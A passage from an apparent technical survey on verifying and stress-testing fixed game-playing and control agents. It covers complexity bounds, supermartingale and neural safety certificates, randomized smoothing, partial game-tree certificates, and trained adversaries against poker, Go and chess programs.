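Both entries in the last row depend on algorithms that run in time polynomial in the length of the list of states, so they take exponential time when the list is exponentially long. Linear programming is such an algorithm when the agent is fixed. When both players are free to choose their strategies, the upper bound relies on the algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai reported in November 2026.

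EXPTIME-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems, because P is proven to be smaller than EXPTIME. NP- and PSPACE-completeness are weaker obstacles, since P might still equal NP or even PSPACE. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) shows that some MDPs with a time limit are also provably intractable when described very compactly. The same researchers' *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997) includes problems that are complete for exponential space.

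A problem can remain this hard even with a time limit, because a long limit can be written in few digits. For example, 1,000,000 steps takes only seven. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes this effect for a deterministic program that receives a single input, which an adversary could supply. Deciding whether some input makes the program accept within $T$ steps is NP-complete if $T$ is at most the length of the description, but NEXP-complete if $T$ is written in binary, meaning that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. Without a limit, the question is undecidable.

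The best response may be too large to write down. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* shows that some MDPs with short descriptions have no optimal strategy of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, collapses. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does. Restricting the adversary to short strategies lowers the problem's complexity class to NP<sup>PP</sup> only if those strategies contain no loops. If a strategy can loop, even evaluating it is PSPACE-complete, according to Littman and colleagues.

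Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, found that long runs are hard to verify even without an adversary. Their agent repeatedly reads its context, a list of its most recent inputs and results, and asks a computer to run a program. Deciding whether it will ever request a program from a forbidden set is PSPACE-complete when the context and running times are limited, even if the verifier can read the agent's full description.

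The proof uses the agent's context as a computer's memory. At each step, the agent reads three neighbouring symbols at the old end of the context, adds one new symbol at the other end and drops the oldest. One pass through the context carries out one step of the simulated computation, and the agent makes the forbidden request only if that computation accepts.

If the verifier can only query the agent, it may have to try every context. Franco and Gershenson construct a harmless agent that visits each possible full context exactly once before repeating itself. If the verifier skips one context, a second agent could make the forbidden request in that one and behave identically in all the others. With two possible symbols and a context 100 symbols long, the verifier needs more than $10^{30}$ queries. The paper's title overstates this result, since safety under these limits is decidable and many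 particular agents may be easy to check.

### What a neural agent adds

Querying a neural agent at every information state takes too long in a large game. A network that answers 10,000 queries a second would need about 1,000 years to cover the information states of limit hold'em. Merging deals that differ only in how the suits are labeled would reduce this to 44 years, but training does not guarantee that the network plays the merged deals alike. A thousand processors could cover every state without merging in a year. If the agent searches for one second before each move, they would need 10,000 years.

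Search programs often make random choices as they explore, and many report only the move they pick. The evaluator then has to estimate the action probabilities by repeating the search. Estimating a single probability to within one percentage point takes up to about 10,000 repetitions.

Memory also enlarges the state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next, and includes these numbers in the system's state. A memory of 256 numbers with 32 bits each has $2^{8192}$ (about $10^{2466}$) possible values.

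Most of those memory contents never occur in a game of limited length. But memory also prevents the evaluator from merging histories that lead to the same position. If the adversary can play 20 moves in any order, there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. An agent without memory responds to the resulting position the same way regardless of the order, while a recurrent agent may respond differently to each one.

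Robots and vehicles raise a further problem because their positions and speeds vary continuously and cannot all be listed. Exact verification is still possible for a limited number of steps if the agent uses ReLU neurons, which return positive inputs unchanged and output 0 otherwise. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network's output is a linear function of its input. If the environment also follows linear rules, Hosseini and colleagues can describe a whole run with linear constraints and an on-or-off variable for each neuron at each step.

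The number of on-off variables grows linearly with the number of steps, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. A network with 64 neurons running for 20 steps has 1,280 variables and up to $2^{1280}$, or about $10^{385}$, combinations. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough to make exact computation feasible.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, proved limits on this approach for ReLU agents without memory. In their model, the environment can move to any of several next states, as if an adversary had chosen it. Verifying properties over a bounded number of steps is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof of at most exponential length. Without a bound, whether the system can reach a given kind of state is undecidable.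 Hosseini and colleagues found that verification for agents with memory is also decidable with a bound on steps and undecidable without one.

Real numbers make undecidability possible because a single real number can store a counter of any size. For example, a network can store $k$ as $1/2^k$ and add one to $k$ by halving the stored value. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses counter machines in this way to prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some input sequence makes a state space model accept. State space models are a recurrent alternative to the transformer networks behind most language models.

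Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so this proof doesn't literally apply to them, but the problem is still hard. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, and therefore provably intractable. The smallest finite automaton that accepts the same inputs as a small transformer can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. If the evaluator considers only inputs of polynomial length, the problem is in NP, because an accepted input is then a short proof.

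## Can a bound on the worst case be proved without visiting every state?

Yes, this is possible in some very large and even infinite games, because the evaluator can prove an upper bound on the adversary's success without finding its best response. The evaluator needs a function $V$ that assigns a number to each state, and a proof that no adversary action can raise $V$ on average. If there are few enough states to list, a linear program finds the best such function. If there are too many, $V$ can be a formula or a neural network, and the evaluator can sometimes check every state at once with a line of algebra.

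### The inequality and its proof

Suppose $V$ is at least 1 at every failure state, is never negative, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,b]\ \le\ V(s)$$

for every other state $s$ and every adversary action $b$. Here $s'$ is the next state, and the average is over chance and the fixed agent's random choices. These are essentially the conditions that the sceptic checked for the guarded computer system, and the proof is the same however many states there are. If play stops at the first failure, the average of $V$ is always at least the probability of a failure so far. That average begins at $V(s_0)$, the value of the starting state, and never rises, so no adversary can cause a failure with probability above $V(s_0)$. If the agent loses 1 at a failure and nothing otherwise, its guaranteed payoff is at least $-V(s_0)$. Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises on average a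 supermartingale.

For example, suppose a fixed controller steers a robot away from a ledge while an adversary pushes it. At each step, the robot moves one metre towards the ledge with probability $p$ and one metre away otherwise. The adversary chooses $p$ afresh each time, but it cannot exceed 1/3. At distance $x$ from the ledge, let $V(x)=2^{-x}$. The average after one step is

$$p\,2^{-(x-1)}+(1-p)\,2^{-(x+1)}=2^{-x}\cdot\frac{1+3p}{2}\ \le\ 2^{-x}.$$

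A robot that starts 20 metres from the ledge therefore falls with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The same algebra applies to infinitely many starting distances. The bound is exact because an adversary that always chooses $p=1/3$ achieves it.

With 100 such robots, the evaluator can add up the 100 values of $2^{-x}$. No term can rise on average, so the sum cannot either. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to check each of the robots' joint positions, which number $10^{300}$ even counting only distances up to 1,000 metres. If every robot starts at 20 metres, the probability that any of them ever falls is below one in 10,000.

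A useful $V$ is hard to find. The constant function 1 satisfies every condition but proves nothing, and most trained agents have no structure as simple as the robots'. The complexity results for large games still apply, since a short, quickly checkable $V$ for every safe agent would imply that NP equals coNP. The inequality also lets the adversary choose a different action in every state, so in a game such as poker it bounds the worst case of the full-information relaxation, which may be far worse than that of the real game.

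### How errors add up

A computed or trained $V$ often slightly violates the inequality. If $V$ can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in one step, it can rise by at most $T\varepsilon$ on average in $T$ steps, so the probability of failure within $T$ steps is at most $V(s_0)+T\varepsilon$. An error of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps it adds 1, which makes the bound useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

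Discounting limits the damage. If each step multiplies the weight of later failures by $\gamma<1$, the approximate condition is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\le V(s)+\varepsilon$. Adding the constant $c=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to $V$ everywhere repairs it, because

$$\gamma\,(\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+c)\ \le\ V(s)+\varepsilon+\gamma c\ =\ V(s)+c.$$

The adversary's discounted success is therefore at most $V(s_0)+\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.001 again adds 0.1.

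Without a time limit or discounting, a tiny error can accumulate into a large one. For the guard that inspects on 1% of visits, the values (0.3, 0.3) miss the inequality by 0.001. An intruder who keeps probing gains that 0.001 on each of about 100 visits before an inspection, which raises the worst case from 0.30 to 0.40.

Rounding errors alone can invalidate a certificate. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) added certificates to the verification tool Storm and found that ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many lists of values that narrowly failed the inequality. They reduced these failures by rounding upper bounds upward and lower bounds downward, and by mixing a little of each old value into the new one so that the values kept moving strictly towards the answer.

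Their checker works with exact fractions, and they proved it correct in Isabelle, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Certificates that pass it are about as trustworthy as certificates can be, although no one has verified the step that translates a model's description into an MDP. Together, an exact solver and the best approximate one produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 test problems, and checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the solver code. The method works for any adversary in a finite MDP, but it still visits every state. Storm usually produced certificates within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time above 10 million.

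### Why sampled states are not enough

Testing the inequality at random states takes much less computation than proving it everywhere. If a million random states satisfy it, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million states violate it. In a system with $10^{30}$ states, that still allows about $3\times10^{24}$ violations. Random play might almost never reach one, but an adversary can steer towards it. A single violation that the adversary can revisit may be enough to break the bound.

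*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) accordingly treats a learned certificate as carrying no guarantee until someone verifies it. One kind of check it describes runs the system many times and concludes that, with high probability, the system stays safe for a limited period. These runs include only the disturbances that happened to occur, so they provide little evidence about an adversary that looks for rare ones.

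A grid of tested states can prove the inequality if nothing changes too quickly between the grid points. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit change in its input. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the constants for $V$, the agent and the system's dynamics, and suppose that every state is within distance $\tau$ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes $V$ by at most $L_V\tau$. It also changes the agent's action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, and therefore the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The inequality holds everywhere if, at each grid point $\tilde{x}$,

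$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})]\ <\ V(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\,\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

The amount of computation this method needs depends mainly on the number of dimensions. A grid with 200 points along each axis has 40,000 points in two dimensions, 1.6 billion in four and about $10^{23}$ in ten.

### Training a neural network to be the certificate

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks as certificates that a neural controller will eventually bring a noisy system to a stable region with probability 1. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to goals such as having a probability of at least $p$ of reaching the target without first hitting an obstacle.

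Their function is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state. For the system to fail, the function's value must rise by a factor of at least $1/(1-p)$, which happens with probability at most $1-p$. The function must also fall by some fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the target. Because it is never negative, it cannot fall forever, so the system must eventually reach either the target or a state where the function is at least $1/(1-p)$.

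The algorithm alternates between a learner, which trains the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier, which checks the stricter conditions on a grid. If any grid points fail, the learner trains on them before the verifier checks again. Poor training can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate, because the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier.

High probabilities are hard to certify this way. For 99.9999%, the function must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at an unsafe state, so it is very steep and needs an extremely fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to output the function's logarithm, which has to rise only to 13.8. In one of the paper's examples, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each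 dimension, which in three dimensions means over 200,000 times fewer points. The paper also gives a quick way to calculate tighter Lipschitz constants.

| Task | State dimensions | Best probability, Žikelić and colleagues | Best probability, Badings and colleagues | Time, Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
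| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | not tested | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | not tested | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| Four-dimensional task | 4 | not tested | 99.99%, in half the runs | up to 90 minutes |

These results overstate what an evaluator could do with a frozen agent, because the learner could change the agent as well as the certificate. Žikelić and colleagues also tried to certify lightly trained agents without changing them, and failed on all three tasks. When they let the learner adjust the agents, it obtained certificates of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. It is unclear whether the frozen agents were unsafe or the algorithm couldn't find a certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same problem with existing neural controllers,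 whose developers often have to retrain them and try again to certify them, with little guidance on what to improve.

The other limitation is that these tasks have no adversary. The disturbances are random noise with a known distribution, and the obstacles do not move. To cover an opponent, the verifier would have to check the inequality at every grid point for every action the opponent could take there. If the opponent's actions are continuous, each dimension of the action adds a dimension to the grid.

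Reinforcement learning may provide candidate certificates with less computation. Many of its algorithms already train a network to estimate the value function, which gives the agent's expected future reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, subtracting the exact value function from its maximum possible value gives a certificate. The result requires that the agent meet its goal with probability 1 and that the average time it takes be bounded. Their experiments used small grid worlds, where they could solve for the function exactly. A network trained on a larger problem would only approximate it, so a verifier would still have to check every state.

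*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) handles a second player who chooses actions freely. One of its certificates can represent infinitely many strategies, including randomized ones, that keep play inside a safe set with a stated probability. This could help developers who retrain their agents, because the old certificate remains valid if the new strategy still follows it.

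### Adversarial disturbances

Control engineers often model the adversary as a disturbance, such as wind or another aircraft, that behaves in the worst possible way. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, study a continuous-time game in which a controller tries to keep the state out of a target region at a set time and a disturbance tries to force it in. The best success probability satisfies a differential equation, which replaces the step-by-step inequality. If a candidate function violates the equation by at most $\eta$ in the unfavourable direction, adding $\eta$ times the remaining time gives a valid bound, just as adding $T\varepsilon$ does in discrete time. The candidate must also satisfy conditions at the final time and at the edges of the region.

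Gim and colleagues trained neural networks to produce candidates for a three-dimensional pursuit problem and for quadrotors with up to ten dimensions. On the parts of the ten-dimensional problem they examined, the error was about 1% relative to a reference solution. But they completed a certificate only for a game with a one-dimensional state. Neither player's strategy is fixed in that game, so the certificate bounds the game value. However, one step of the candidate method fixes the controller and calculates the disturbance's best response, which is the calculation needed to evaluate a fixed agent.

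Other methods handle more dimensions by proving something narrower. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with a function whose growth is limited by the size of the disturbances. A verifier then splits the state space into pieces and bounds the function on each one. The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a matrix-inequality method that Junnarkar and colleagues derived for comparison. Here too, the certified controller was trained to be certifiable.

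Reachability analysis calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could enter. If the set never touches a failure state, no disturbance within the assumed limits can cause a failure. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies this to robot arms, quadrotors and systems with up to 72 dimensions. It can handle so many because it follows one set forward from the start and doesn't need a grid over the whole space. But the set always has to be somewhat too large, and the excess at each step carries over to the next. Over a long run, the set may grow until it touches a failure state that the real system could never reach.

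### Adding noise to the agent's observations

Randomised smoothing changes the agent so that sampled games can provide a guarantee. It adds random noise to everything the agent observes, so a small shift by an attacker barely changes the distribution of what the agent sees. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extended this method from image classifiers to agents that act over many steps.

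Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noisy agent reaches some target score with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. Let $B$ be the attacker's total budget, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over the whole game. Under any such attack, the agent reaches the target score with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

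where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $p=0.99$, the guarantee is 0.91 for a budget of $\sigma$, 0.63 for $2\sigma$ and 0.25 for $3\sigma$.

The evaluator only has to estimate $p$, and 10,000 games without an attack are enough to estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points, regardless of the number of states. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound holds even if the attacker chooses each shift after seeing everything that has happened so far, because the noise at the next step is independent of the past. Wu and colleagues, in their certificates from the same period, treated each step separately and assumed an attacker who does not adapt, according to *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

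Smoothing gives weaker guarantees in longer games. An attacker who shifts every observation by $0.1\sigma$ uses a total budget of $\sigma$ over 100 steps but $3.2\sigma$ over 1,000 steps, which cuts the guarantee from 0.91 to 0.20. More noise increases the protection, but *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* found that too much lowers the agent's reward. The certificate also covers only the noisy agent, so the agent must keep its noise when deployed. Like any certificate against small shifts in observations, it does not cover an opponent who changes the actual position, for instance by placing a stone in Go.

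### Expanding only part of a game tree

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, produce certificates against real opponents by expanding part of the game tree and replacing each unexplored branch with bounds on the payoffs it could contain. To bound a fixed agent's guaranteed payoff, the evaluator assumes the agent gets its lowest possible payoff in every unexplored branch, then calculates the adversary's best response in this smaller game. The agent's payoff against any adversary in the full game is at least the resulting value.

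This works well if the agent rarely enters the unexplored branches. Suppose an agent makes 40 moves, each time playing its most likely move with probability 99.9%, and the payoff is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Whatever the adversary does, the agent plays some other move at least once in 3.9% of games. An evaluator can ignore all the other moves and count those games as losses, which lowers the guaranteed payoff by at most 0.08. But the remaining tree is as large as a deterministic agent's, with about $10^{59}$ endings if the adversary has 30 legal moves per turn.

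Zhang and Sandholm point out that a game without chance or hidden information can have an exact certificate of about $\sqrt N$ nodes, where $N$ is the number of endings, if the players alternate and always have the same number of moves to choose from. Some games with hidden information have no small certificate. Their example is repeated matching pennies, where one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. Only one player learns the other's earlier choices. Good play requires randomising in every round, so no large part of the tree is unlikely enough to ignore, and even an approximate certificate must include nearly the whole tree.

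One algorithm searches for an equilibrium and a certificate at the same time. It expands the branches that matter to players who are optimistic about the unexplored parts of the game. In the bidding game Goofspiel, players bid for a series of prizes, and each player uses each of their cards once.

| Game | Nodes in the game | Nodes in the certificate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-card Goofspiel, open bids | 2,006,323 | 4,438 | 0.2% |
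| Six-card Goofspiel, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 171,343 | 8.5% |
| Five-card Goofspiel, hidden bids, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 1,388,172 | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker with 13 card ranks | 3,578,472 | 105,769 | 3.0% |

The Leduc game has infinitely many nodes because players can raise without limit. The table counts only nodes with at most 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never had to search beyond these, so it solved an infinite game exactly with a finite certificate.

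These certificates are for strategies that the algorithm itself found. Such strategies often give many actions zero probability. Neural agents rarely do, so their evaluator can skip fewer branches without loosening the bound. A follow-up, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), shows how certificates can bound a given strategy's exploitability when the evaluator can learn the game only by playing it. In its experiments, building a useful certificate took fewer samples than the game had nodes.

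None of the methods described here has certified an agent against an opponent in a game as large as Go or no-limit hold'em. Grids do not help in Go because a single stone can decide the game, and nearby positions can have opposite results. KataGo's estimate of its opponent's chance of winning, a natural candidate for $V$, cannot satisfy the inequality. KataGo rates an empty board as roughly even, but the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won the great majority of its games, so the estimate must have risen on average at some point in those games, which a valid certificate cannot do.

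## How is a best response learned, and what does it prove?

In a game as large as Go or no-limit hold'em, evaluators usually train an adversary against the fixed agent and measure how well the adversary does. If this learned best response wins, the agent has a weakness of at least that size, but a loss doesn't show that the agent is safe, because a different adversary might still beat it.

### Training an adversary

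The evaluator freezes the agent, so its replies become part of the adversary's environment. Any reinforcement learning algorithm for a single decision-maker can then train the adversary. The adversary usually starts as a neural network with random weights and plays many games against the agent, and it is rewarded for the agent's losses.

Two algorithms are commonly used to train the adversary. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and the adversary mostly plays the action with the highest predicted total. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the adversary's action probabilities directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limiting how far the probabilities can move in one update. Both algorithms require playing against the agent many times, but neither requires access to its weights.

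After training, the evaluator freezes the adversary too and measures its results in fresh games, because the training results would overstate its strength. Suppose the evaluator saves 100 versions of an adversary, each with a true win rate of 50%, and tests each one in 1,000 games. By luck alone, the best version will win about 54% of them. In another 1,000 games, its expected win rate is still only 50%.

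A trained adversary can find weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN adversaries against agents for six two-player video games. In the Atari game *Boxing*, agents trained by self-play sometimes hid in a corner. This works against average opponents, who may never find the agent there, but the adversary learned to reach the corner and hit the agent repeatedly. Against the best self-play agent, the adversary's score climbed to 99.5 points a game.

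### Sampling error and optimisation error

Let $\hat\sigma$ be the trained adversary and $\hat u$ the agent's average payoff against it in $n$ fresh games. The difference between this measurement and the true worst case has two parts:

$$\hat u-g(\pi)=\underbrace{\hat u-u(\pi,\hat\sigma)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{u(\pi,\hat\sigma)-g(\pi)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

Sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of games. If the adversary wins 700 of 1,000 games, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the adversary's long-run win rate is 70% ± 3 points with 95% confidence. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and the game value is 0, the low end of that range, 67%, puts the agent's exploitability at 0.67 − 0.33, or at least about 0.34.

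An adversary that wins none of 1,000 games probably has a long-run win rate below 0.3%, since at that rate it would have only a 5% chance of winning none. A million games without a win would lower the limit to about three in a million. The limit applies only to the adversary that played those games, however many there were, and another adversary might win every game.

Evaluators can also reduce sampling error by correcting for luck. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports 44,852 games of no-limit hold'em between the DeepStack program and 33 professional players. The program won 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per game. Subtracting the estimated effects of lucky cards and of the program's own random choices gave an estimate of 486 ± 40. Without the correction, that precision would have taken about 30 times as many games.

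Optimisation error is never negative, and more test games do not reduce it. The guard that inspects on 1% of visits shows how large it can be. An intruder that strikes immediately succeeds with probability 0.300, and one that probes once before striking succeeds with probability 0.301. A learner that compares these two plans by trying them needs more than a million games of each to tell them apart reliably. With less training, it may well settle on striking immediately. Testing it on a million fresh games would then give a success rate of 0.300 ± 0.001, although an intruder that keeps probing succeeds with probability 0.40.

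*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), which studies algorithms that build up a population of strategies for each player, gives an exact formula for this error. Exploitability in the full game equals exploitability by the strategies found so far plus a gap due to the strategies not yet found. If the population for attacking the rock-heavy agent contains only rock and scissors, the agent seems unexploitable, because the missing strategy, paper, accounts for all of its exploitability, 0.25.

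An exact best response measures this gap. If the evaluator can instead certify the two players' best-response values to within $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, then NashConv, the sum of those values, is correct to within $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$. Training an adversary gives a value that some strategy achieves, but no such bound on how much better another strategy could do.

### Local best response

An adversary can test a fixed agent without learning. Local best response, the one-step adversary that Lisý and Bowling designed for no-limit hold'em, calculates each move from the agent's action probabilities.

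It keeps a probability for each two-card hand the agent might hold and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the agent acts. The update is exact if the evaluator can query the agent's strategy for every hand.

The adversary then compares its possible actions, assuming that both players will check or call until the end unless the agent folds immediately. Suppose the pot contains $P$ chips, there is no bet to match, and the adversary would win a showdown with probability $w$. Checking is worth $wP$. A bet of $a$ chips makes the agent fold with probability $f$ and leaves the adversary with a chance $w'$ of beating the hands that do not fold, so it is worth

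$$fP+(1-f)\,\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')\,a\big].$$

With 10 chips in the pot and a chance $w=0.4$ of winning, the adversary expects 4 chips from checking. If it bets 10, the agent folds 60% of the time. When the agent calls, the adversary's chance of winning falls to 0.25. The bet is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the adversary bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and the programs that finished second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. They also tested Full Cards, a program that treats every hand as distinct but plans for only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. The table shows how much the adversary won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with different sets of actions. When the adversary could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

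| Adversary's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

In its best setting, the adversary won more than 3 big blinds a hand from each of the four competition programs, whereas a program that folds every hand loses only 0.75. Most of the programs' losses did not depend on unusual bets. The programs had almost always prepared for the two bet sizes in the second row, so Lisý and Bowling mainly blame the programs' practice of treating similar hands as identical.

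### Why can fewer options give a higher bound?

Local best response sometimes does worse when it has more actions to choose from, whereas a true best response never can, because it can ignore the extra ones. Local best response won 4,020 from Slumbot with two bet sizes but 3,763 with 56. Letting it bet in the first two rounds reduced its winnings from Slumbot much further, to 763. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won less with 56 bet sizes in every round than when it could only fold or call.

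The cause is the adversary's short lookahead. Against an agent that always calls, the best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it bets on half of all hands, wins three-quarters of those bets, and earns an average of 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even though later cards may lower that chance, and earns only 34 big blinds a hand. When Lisý and Bowling made local best response check or call through the first two rounds, it earned 49.

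Against agents that do fold, an early bet has another drawback. The agent may fold before it has put much money in the pot, and the adversary then misses the chance to exploit a more expensive mistake later.

Every setting produces a legal strategy, so every figure in the table is a lower bound on exploitability, up to sampling error. The evaluator can keep the highest figure for each program, but these maximums do not establish a ranking. Act1's is lower than Slumbot's, yet Act1 could still have larger weaknesses that a one-step search misses.

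This happened with Full Cards. When limited to the two bet sizes that the program plans for, local best response lost 536 a hand. An exact best response with the same bet sizes wins 90 a hand, so the optimisation error was 626. The adversary won 2,403 a hand when it could use bet sizes that Full Cards had not planned for.

### What did DeepStack's result show?

DeepStack, the program that beat the professionals, solves a small part of the game at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy. Neural networks estimate the value of positions beyond its lookahead. Moravčík and colleagues ran local best response against DeepStack in four settings, and the adversary lost every time, by 383 to 775 thousandths of a big blind per game. In its worst setting, the adversary did about as badly as one that folds every hand.

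DeepStack beat the adversary in all four settings, an improvement on earlier programs. Full Cards won in two but lost heavily in the two that allowed 56 bet sizes. DeepStack therefore probably lacks the kind of weakness that one-step search exploited in earlier programs.

The test put no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, though. According to Moravčík and colleagues, it shows that finding the program's flaws would take a more sophisticated search, not that the program is flawless. They also prove that the exploitability of their general method is at most $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt T$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates, $T$ is the number of solving steps at each decision, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. But the theorem does not cover a shortcut that DeepStack uses to play at human speed, which is to consider only a few bet sizes in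 its lookahead.

### Learning with search

Timbers and colleagues wanted a test like local best response, but one that needed no poker knowledge. Their method, approximate best response, replaces local best response's one-step formula with a deeper search guided by a trained network.

At each of its turns, the adversary samples the agent's hidden information from the exact probabilities implied by the agent's strategy and past actions. It then simulates play from that point, using the agent's own policy to choose the agent's moves. Each simulation stops at the end of the game or at a position whose value the network estimates. The adversary repeats this process, 800 times per move in the card and dice games, and uses the results to choose its move. The network then trains on completed games to predict the search's choices and the final outcomes.

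The sampling step prevents the adversary from using the agent's actual cards. If it searched from those cards, it would have information that a best response doesn't have, and its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on what a best response can win. The method therefore works only where the evaluator can list the possible hidden information and calculate its probabilities, as in two-player poker.

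In Leduc poker and a small version of Liar's Dice, the learned adversaries recovered between 86% and 99.6% of the exact NashConv. Both extremes came from playing against an agent that plays Leduc uniformly at random. The adversary reached 99.6% when it stored a separate estimate for each information state and 86% when it used a neural network to generalise across them. The 86% figure is more relevant to larger games, which require a network.

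Timbers and colleagues also compared their method with local best response on three simple hold'em strategies whose exact NashConv they could calculate. The figures are in big blinds per game, summed over both seats.

| Fixed agent | Exact NashConv | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
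| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

(The paper's text describes this game as no-limit hold'em and its caption as limit. An agent that always calls loses 50 big blinds a hand in no-limit with full stacks, so the much smaller figure here suggests limit.)

Each method fell about a third short of the exact worst-case figure against one of these agents. Local best response assumes that the agent will keep calling, which is true of the agent that always calls. Beating the random player requires planning several steps ahead, which local best response does not do. The higher of the two results is at least 98.9% of the exact figure in every row, which is a good reason to run different kinds of adversaries.

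Learning a best response is a poor choice whenever it can be computed exactly. In Leduc poker, the exact computation took 30 microseconds and learning took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. Learning is useful only in games too large for exact computation, where no one can check how much of the agent's exploitability the learned response has found.

### Success in Go, failure in chess

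For Go and chess, Timbers and colleagues trained their own agents in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself and searches before each move. Training the adversaries took about a day, using 64 specialised AI chips to play games and four to train the network.

The Go agent won every game against the established programs Pachi and GNU Go, but the adversary still learned to beat it. Having the agent run more simulations before each move made the exploit take longer to find but never prevented it.

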